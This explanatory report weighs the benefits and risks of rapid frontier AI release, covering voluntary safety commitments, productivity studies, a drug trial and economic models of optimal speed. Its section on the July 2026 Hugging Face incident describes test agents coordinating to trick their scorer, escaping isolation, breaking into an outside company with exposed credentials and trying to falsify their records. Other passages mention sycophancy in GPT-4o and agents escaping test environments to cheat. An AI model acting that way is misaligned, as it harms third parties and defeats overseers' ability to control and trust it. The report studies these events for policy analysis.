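# Fast deployment of frontier AI: weighing benefits against risks, and voluntary safety commitments as a response

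## What is being decided when a frontier model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, answer graduate-level science questions, summarise a contract and operate a computer on someone's behalf. A small number of companies, known as developers or labs, train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each developer decides, largely on its own, how soon to put a new model to use. Earlier use brings the benefits sooner but leaves less time to find and reduce the dangers. Since 2023 the United States has relied mostly on the companies' own promises to limit those dangers, and people disagree sharply about whether that is enough.

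Frontier models have become very capable very quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and now they write most of the software at the big AI companies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra, the company's newest line of models, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

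### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process text, images and sound for weeks or months, while a learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network influence one another. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that a program can check. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Finally, the developer connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests.

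Some safety decisions come before training is finished. A model can do damage while it is practising on computer tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training.

The first people to use a finished model are usually the company's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, defined as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use their best models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Some models are never released. *Anthropic Risk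 Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the company's report of August 2026, discusses an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic's reasons for not releasing Model 2 are partly guesswork. The model may be too specialised for customers or too dangerous, or the company may have worried about speeding up other developers.

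A developer can give outsiders different levels of access to a model. It can limit access to chosen users, such as security teams who repair flaws in widely used software before attackers get comparable tools. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up, through a website, an app, or a programming interface that lets other companies build the model into their products. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can study the model, adapt it and run it on their own computers, including researchers and small firms who could never afford to train one like it.

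Company executives make nearly all of these decisions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where a drug company must send its trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing. An AI developer has to disclose much less while it builds a model and uses it internally, and most legal duties begin at external release. Newer rules in California, New York and the European Union apply somewhat earlier. The US federal government has a procedure for vetting frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the details. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups objected to the secrecy.

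### What a developer can take back

A company can shut off a model that only its staff use, revoke a tester's access, and change or withdraw a model on general release, because it controls the machines that run the model. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights, and everyone with a copy then decides how to use the model. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall published weights. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where no one monitors them.

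Withdrawing a model from general release is only a partial remedy. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer does not need the teacher's weights, and some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. A company that withdraws its model after six months therefore cannot withdraw the students that others have trained on its outputs, or the attack code that somebody obtained from it in the second week.

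A model can cause harm even if it is kept inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. So the date of public release, which gets most of the attention, is not the only date that matters. If a developer delays the launch by three months but uses the model for its own research in the meantime, the delay postpones only some of the risk.

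### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to help commit fraud, carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as when a model invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives bad medical advice while trying to do what the user asked. Accidents get more serious when the model works as an agent, taking actions by itself over many steps, because a person has less chance to intervene before the damage happens.

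Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which a model pursues such aims covertly and strategically, perhaps while the company is relying on it to do AI research. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ran to the end of 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. The Hugging Face break-in, which came some months later, is hard to classify because the test called for hacking, but OpenAI itself places it among cases of "misaligned model activity".

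Extra time before release helps with misuse, accidents and misalignment in different ways. Against misuse, a developer can spend the time building filters, and defenders can spend it repairing software. Accidents are harder to discover in a laboratory, because performance on tests before release is a poor guide to performance in the world, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". A month with a few thousand real users may reveal more than another month of testing. Misalignment is hard to address with either more testing or a limited release. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it used to be, and the danger can start with internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's precautions along similar lines: containing models in isolated environments during research, testing their alignment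 and watching them closely once staff use them, and guarding against misuse and misalignment at scale after external release.

All three can involve harm that people can recover from and harm that they cannot. A bank can refund the victim of a scam and a programmer can fix a bug, but nobody can undo the deaths in an epidemic. Where harm is recoverable, a developer can reasonably release a model, watch what goes wrong and correct it, which is how most software improves. That method fails when the first serious error does irreversible harm, and much of the argument about speed is about how often this will happen with frontier models.

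### What waiting costs and what it buys

If a developer holds back a finished model for three months, patients, students, programmers and scientists must do without it, and whatever they would have done with it comes later or not at all. Some of those losses are irreversible, because a person who dies in March gains nothing from a treatment that arrives in June. Delay can also reduce safety. OpenAI argues that there is now a "defender's window", a brief period in which advanced AI can give people who protect computer systems an advantage over those who attack them. Defenders who don't have the model miss that opportunity.

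In return for delaying a release, the developer gets time to test the model, fix the problems it finds and prepare for those it cannot fix. The delay helps only if people use that time well. Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may write bad rules, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

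A developer is not a neutral judge of these benefits and risks, because it gains revenue, investment and a stronger market position from an early release, while the harm from a large cyberattack or an epidemic would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who complains that competition drives unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". Developers do bear some of the risk. Duball also reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". And customers often gain more from a model than they pay for it, so some of the loss from waiting falls on people outside the company too. But legal liability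 is limited, because a court can take no more than a company has, and the worst outcomes that people discuss would cost far more than that.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how likely a model is to help an attacker or escape control depends on how carefully the developer trains it, what safeguards it adds and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong. That seems right, and it means the question is what a company has done before release and who can check it, rather than whether the company releases early.

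### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that the law did not require the company to make. These promises come in three forms, which differ in who writes them and how hard they are to keep.

The first is a company's own safety framework, a document stating which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers use these frameworks to name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to build and use a biological weapon. They then tie the test results to decisions about development and deployment. A capability threshold is the level at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" threshold for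 cybersecurity, which required stronger protections under the company's framework. The company both sets the threshold and judges whether a model has reached it.

Companies make other promises jointly with a government. *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they’ll develop AI responsibly* reports that seven companies did so in 2023, including promises on cybersecurity and watermarks for AI-generated content. More followed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The latest is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of September 2026, which mainly covers internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A joint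 pledge does let the public hold several rivals to the same text, which a company's own framework cannot do.

A promise to slow down is different because the company gives up time, which is most of what it competes for. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks, to January, and is moving over 100 staff to safety work. Amodei wants to slow the frontier but thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this falls far short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would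 probably require an international agreement. The two differ over how close anyone is to knowing how to make a very powerful AI safe. If that knowledge is a year or two away, a few careful companies and a domestic law might be enough.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary promises at the White House.
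- September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability join them, as a fact sheet on Longterm Wiki records.
- November 2023: governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
- 21 May 2024: leading developers agree to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- February 2025: governments meet in Paris, and more companies appear on the Seoul list.
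- During 2025: twelve companies publish or update safety frameworks, by the count of Bengio and colleagues.
- 2 June 2026: the White House issues the executive order behind its voluntary review of frontier models.
- July 2026: OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face.
- 4 August 2026: the White House goes over its review framework with developers and keeps the text private.
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI announces that Astra has reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.
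- September 2026: Amodei publishes a first essay calling for a slowdown, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, treats as part one of the November essay.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic discloses its training delay, and Amodei proposes principles for a federal law.
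- 1 December 2026: Lifland replies with the case for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

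## Measured benefits and harms of fast release

Programmers took up frontier models early, and their work leaves detailed records, so the best evidence on what the models add comes from software.

### Output at work

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier, and compared the changes in their output. People who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, saved 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions.

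Demirer and colleagues think the gain shrinks because people still have to review the code, combine it and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. To see how strong that limit is, suppose that a stage's output Y depends equally on incoming code X and human effort H. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. If AI makes the supply of code infinite and people work no harder, Y rises only to about 1.26. (The equal weights are for illustration.)

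Even the 30% may overstate the benefit to the public. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the value.

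*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such company. In June 2025 its technology chief told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are bundles of code that programmers submit for colleagues to approve. The study had records on 802 developers and based its estimates on 564 of them. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but AI accounted for only part of that rise. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods miss gains that grow with practice.

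The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI reviewers came to cover 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but this coarse measure would miss many defects. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its use, so He and colleagues treat their result as closer to an upper bound than an average.

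Neither study assigned AI tools at random. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) reports three company experiments that did, with 4,867 developers and an early autocomplete tool. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. But in a 2025 randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, experienced developers were 19% slower with AI agents. The agents have improved a great deal since then. AI very probably now raises programmers' output, but how much of the increase reaches anyone outside the company is much less certain.

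### A drug found with AI

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used generative AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing progressively harder. In Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, the company reports that its AI tools have cut the average time from starting a project to choosing a candidate drug to 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years.

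The drug then has to pass the same trials as any other. BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF* describes a trial in which doctors at 22 Chinese sites gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses, without patients or doctors knowing which. The trial mainly tested safety, but the doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 in those on the placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was short and each of its four groups was small.

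Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese market note on the announcement, the company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and follow each for 52 weeks. Full results therefore cannot come before September 2027, and regulators would still have to review them.

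The drug rentosertib is the best-known medical success of AI so far, but it provides little evidence about how fast a company should release a frontier model. Insilico found it with its own specialised tools and did not need to wait for a new chatbot. Releasing a chatbot sooner would also not shorten the year that each patient spends in the trial.

### What a few months' delay would cost

When a developer holds back a new model for three months, its customers lose only the improvement over the old one, which researchers have had trouble measuring. Three new Claude models came out while He and colleagues were studying a company, but they could not separate any model's effect from the general rise in AI use. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues do find that gains grew from one generation of tools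 to the next, and that the timing of those gains followed major model launches. So better models matter, but the loss from getting one three months later may be too small to detect in a single firm.

Adoption is also slow. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 23% of Americans used AI at work daily in November 2025, up from 15% in April, while 45% never used it at work. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 49% of adults used chatbots. Bengio and colleagues estimate that probably fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

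How much benefit a three-month delay loses depends on whether adoption continues during the delay, even if few people would have used the model in those months. Suppose a firm needs ten months with a new tool to get its full benefit. If those ten months can start only when the tool arrives, the firm reaches the full benefit three months late, and over the long run it loses three months of benefit at the full rate, however slowly it started. If staff can learn on the older model in the meantime, or if the real obstacle is a shortage of reviewers, the firm loses much less. The developers in the study by He and colleagues kept building up experience while the models changed, which suggests that programming is closer to the second case.

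How much an earlier model release speeds up new drugs depends on what is holding up their development. If the hard part is finding a good molecule, a model that comes three months late can make the medicine three months late, even if approval is years away. But if promising molecules are already waiting for money, patients and trial sites, finding another one sooner changes little.

The loss from delaying a release could be much larger when the new model can do something the old one cannot do at all, such as finding serious flaws in software before attackers do. An average across office workers would not show this loss.

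### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented serious incident so far, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, happened during testing. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

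OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking test, each supposedly alone. Some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. On 8 July one of these agents started a message board where other agents could reach it. More than 50 were using it within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually joined. They divided up work, and one agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Most of this effort went into finding a way to trick the program that would score them. Some agents ruined their own chances on the test to run experiments for the others.

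Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as correct answers. They did not use the codes, because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Hoping to learn more about the scoring, the agents looked for records of the test on Hugging Face, found working login details left exposed on the internet, and on 11 July broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because it might help the group. At least a fifth of the agents also showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small, successful tests of this. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than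 a person.

The attack faded on 12 July when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the runs ended.

The investigators had unusually good but limited access. They spent six days on site. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions and could remove confidential material, though the investigators state that they noted any important cuts. They could not question the main model involved and had to rely on AI to read most of the records. Their remit did not cover how much damage the agents did or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Lawsuits and a pause in some of OpenAI's training followed.

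The incident involved mainly an internal model and happened during testing, which people want developers to spend more time on, so it was not simply a case of releasing too fast. Longer testing with the same weak isolation would have created more opportunities for the same thing to happen. Haste may have left the isolation and the test itself in poor order, but the investigation did not cover that. The OpenAI incident shows that a large group of agents can turn a flawed exercise into an attack on an outside company without anyone asking them to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

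### Harm after release

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, is a plainer example of a release that should have waited. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April and started to withdraw it three days later. The usual tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Another week of the same tests would probably not have revealed the problem, but stopping to investigate the testers' concerns might have. OpenAI described how the model behaved but not how many people it harmed,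 and nobody can work out that number from the complaints of users who noticed the problem.

The evidence of deliberate misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups are using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic detected the attacks because the group was using a model on Anthropic's own servers, so the known cases probably underrepresent attacks that use models run elsewhere.

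The harm from a fast release, like the benefit, depends on what a delay would have changed. If the same attackers would have gotten a comparable model from another company three months later, holding this one back gives defenders three months to repair their systems.

The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Models can give expert-level details about pathogens and laboratory instructions, but Bengio and colleagues caution that it is still hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would stop someone with that information. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out the danger, although they had not seen it happen.

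### The evidence dilemma

Those developers faced a version of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe for governments. Early action may prove unnecessary, but there may be no proof that it was needed until a disaster happens.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* shows how quickly evidence can become outdated. It drew on research published before December 2025 and judged that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working together on an operation that lasted several days. A legislator who relied on the report that month would have been reading about much weaker systems, even though it was the best survey available.

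A cautious release rule has to state what evidence would allow the developer to go ahead. Nobody can prove that a model is harmless, so a rule that stops a release whenever harm cannot be ruled out would stop every release. The strength of the evidence also differs between risks. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity, but for dangers from future abilities they have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. It makes little sense to demand the same standard of proof for both kinds of risk, or to treat them as equally established.

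Catastrophes are particularly hard to weigh because the absence of one so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Under a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in n trials, its risk per trial is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. If every frontier model release carried the same independent risk, 30 releases without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only a risk above roughly 10% per release. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take about 300 safe releases, and even a 1% chance of a very large disaster would be alarming. In reality, each model is more capable than the last, so even 300 safe releases would not establish that the next one carries the same low risk. Economists who include this risk in a formula therefore have to rely heavily on judgement to estimate its size.

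Benefits are easier to count than harms because they happen often, the people who receive them can report them, and companies log them automatically, while a prevented epidemic leaves no record. But easy counts can miss what matters. Researchers could count every pull request in a company and still not know what the added code was worth, and some of the largest benefits, such as a scientific discovery that arrives a year early, are nearly as hard to quantify as catastrophes. Near misses provide a little evidence about harms. The Hugging Face attack was not a catastrophe, but outsiders learned far more from it than they would have from another month without an incident.

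### What the public thinks about speed

In an Associated Press and NORC poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said AI technology in the US was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%.

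In a Pew survey on 17–23 February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults a similar question, whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. 63% said too quickly, 19% the right pace and 2% too slowly. Another 16% were not sure, an answer that barely appears in the AP-NORC results. Among the rest, 75% said too quickly, so the near-identical headline figures do not show that opinion stayed the same between February and September. YouGov (2026) got 71% with a similar question in May.

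These majorities are large and cross party lines, but none of the pollsters asked whether a company should hold back a finished model for three months, or mentioned anything people would give up by waiting. Respondents may also have had different worries. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. Extra safety testing could help keep AI under human control, but it would do very little for a truck driver who expects to be replaced by a machine.

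## How economists calculate the best speed

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but that does not settle how much risk a given benefit would justify. Economists study this question by imagining a planner, a single decision-maker who wants the best outcome for everyone and controls how fast the technology advances. Nobody has that power, and real developers face competition, so the planner's answer is mainly useful as a standard for judging what companies and governments do. Most of these models are about AI that could transform the economy or kill everyone, so they give little direct guidance on whether to delay an ordinary release by three months, but they help identify which facts matter most.

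### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g while it runs, but has a chance d of killing everyone in each year of use. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). The planner switches the AI off at that point, and if humanity has survived, each person consumes c every year from then on. To simplify the algebra, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

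A utility function, u(c), measures how much wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counting as zero. The planner chooses T to make expected utility, e^(−dT) × u(c), as large as possible. Running the AI for one more year costs d × u(c), the chance of extinction times the wellbeing that people would lose. The benefit is g × c × u′(c), because consumption rises by gc and each extra unit of it adds u′(c) to wellbeing. The planner should continue while the benefit is larger than the cost, and stop when they are equal:

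u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and they would pay more for an extra year of life. The left-hand side therefore rises over time until it reaches g/d.

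Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and has a 1% chance a year of causing extinction. Then g/d is 10, and the planner should run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists describe with a number for risk aversion.

When risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, so doubling a person's consumption adds the same wellbeing whether they start rich or poor. The value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. This value reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which means people are about 55 times richer. If consumption grows 10% a year, this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

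With a risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. This value reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years.

If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/d is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on, at any level of risk aversion. With 10% growth, the planner should use the AI only if the danger is below about 1.7% a year. An AI that added only one percentage point to growth would justify a danger of at most 0.17% a year. Even with logarithmic utility and fast growth, raising the danger from 1% to 1.25% cuts the best period of use from 40 years to 20. Nobody can estimate the danger that precisely, and Jones describes his own figures for it as "completely made up".

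### When more wealth stops helping

Risk aversion matters so much because it determines whether wellbeing has an upper limit. Wellbeing has no limit under logarithmic utility, but with a risk aversion of 2, utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only one-sixth better.

Jones explores this in a second model, where the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the start. Suppose AI would immediately make everyone infinitely rich, and consumption would stay the same without it. With a risk aversion of 2, the gamble is worth taking if (1 − risk) × 7 is more than 6, so the risk must be below one in seven. But Jones assumes people would also get richer without AI, through ordinary growth of 2% a year. Over time, that growth would provide half of the same gain, so the highest acceptable risk falls to one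 in fourteen, or 7.1%. With a risk aversion of 3, it is 2.6%. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, which Jones finds "unappealing".

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a wider range of futures, including some where extinction comes long after AI has taken control. They also find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might give up the technology altogether if some danger remained. The second result fails only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

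Economists can estimate risk aversion from people's choices about insurance, savings and dangerous jobs, but those choices involve fairly ordinary changes in income. Nobody has observed how much better life is in a society 55 times richer than today's. The curve relating income to well-being could therefore be accurate near today's incomes but wrong far above them.

### Why longer lives change the answer

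The planner accepts much more risk if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With a risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10%, the highest acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Most of this increase comes from lower mortality rather than greater wealth. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year for distance in time and another 1% for the chance of dying. If the death rate halves, the total discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. The planner would then accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. Extra years of life also don't lose value in this model the way extra consumption does.

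The economic case for taking large risks with AI is therefore mainly medical. But Jones assumes that death rates fall as soon as the planner adopts AI, while a medicine such as rentosertib still has to go through trials. And if specialised AI tools could produce most of the new medicine, they would provide much of the benefit without the risk of a more general system.

### How much to spend on safety

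Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks what society should pay to make it safer. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP because of Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

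How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Because these values are uncertain, Jones also picked them at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere from zero to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65% of cases it was at least 1%, or roughly $850 per American, and in 33% it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money could do little to reduce it. These calculations place no value on future generations.

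The calculation is a good argument for spending more on safety research than society does now, but a weaker one for any particular amount. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and Jones does not model whether safety researchers could use that much money well.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Jones's planner knows how dangerous AI is. Real decision-makers have to find out, and the best speed depends on where the information comes from.

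In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that can spread through many sectors of the economy but may prove open to misuse. Society learns about the danger over time. In their model, the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and then at an increasing pace.

Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that any danger would have a 50% chance of being discovered each year. If no danger is discovered in the first year, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 11%. It falls to 6% after a second such year and 3% after a third. A planner might therefore allow the technology in a few sectors in the first year and in many more by the fourth. This caution is especially valuable in sectors that cannot easily go back to their old methods if something goes wrong.

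Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to how productive the technology is. If the technology improves quickly, the possible damage also grows quickly, so it is more important to understand the technology before adopting it.

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because it assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it. Economic Policy's summary of the work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples of harms that are hard to assess before AI is on the market. If people learn nothing by waiting, faster adoption brings the benefits and reveals the problems sooner.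 The argument is stronger when society can reverse its decision.

Frontier models involve both kinds of learning. Gans's argument fits the GPT-4o update well, because OpenAI learned how badly the model flattered people only by releasing the update, and could then withdraw it. It fits poorly when the developer has published the weights, or when the harm that a release would reveal is an epidemic.

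People can also learn from experiments before release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox, an isolated setting for experiments. After the experiments, the regulator decides whether the developer may release the algorithm or must withdraw it. A tax on expected harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator does not know what each developer believes.

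### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

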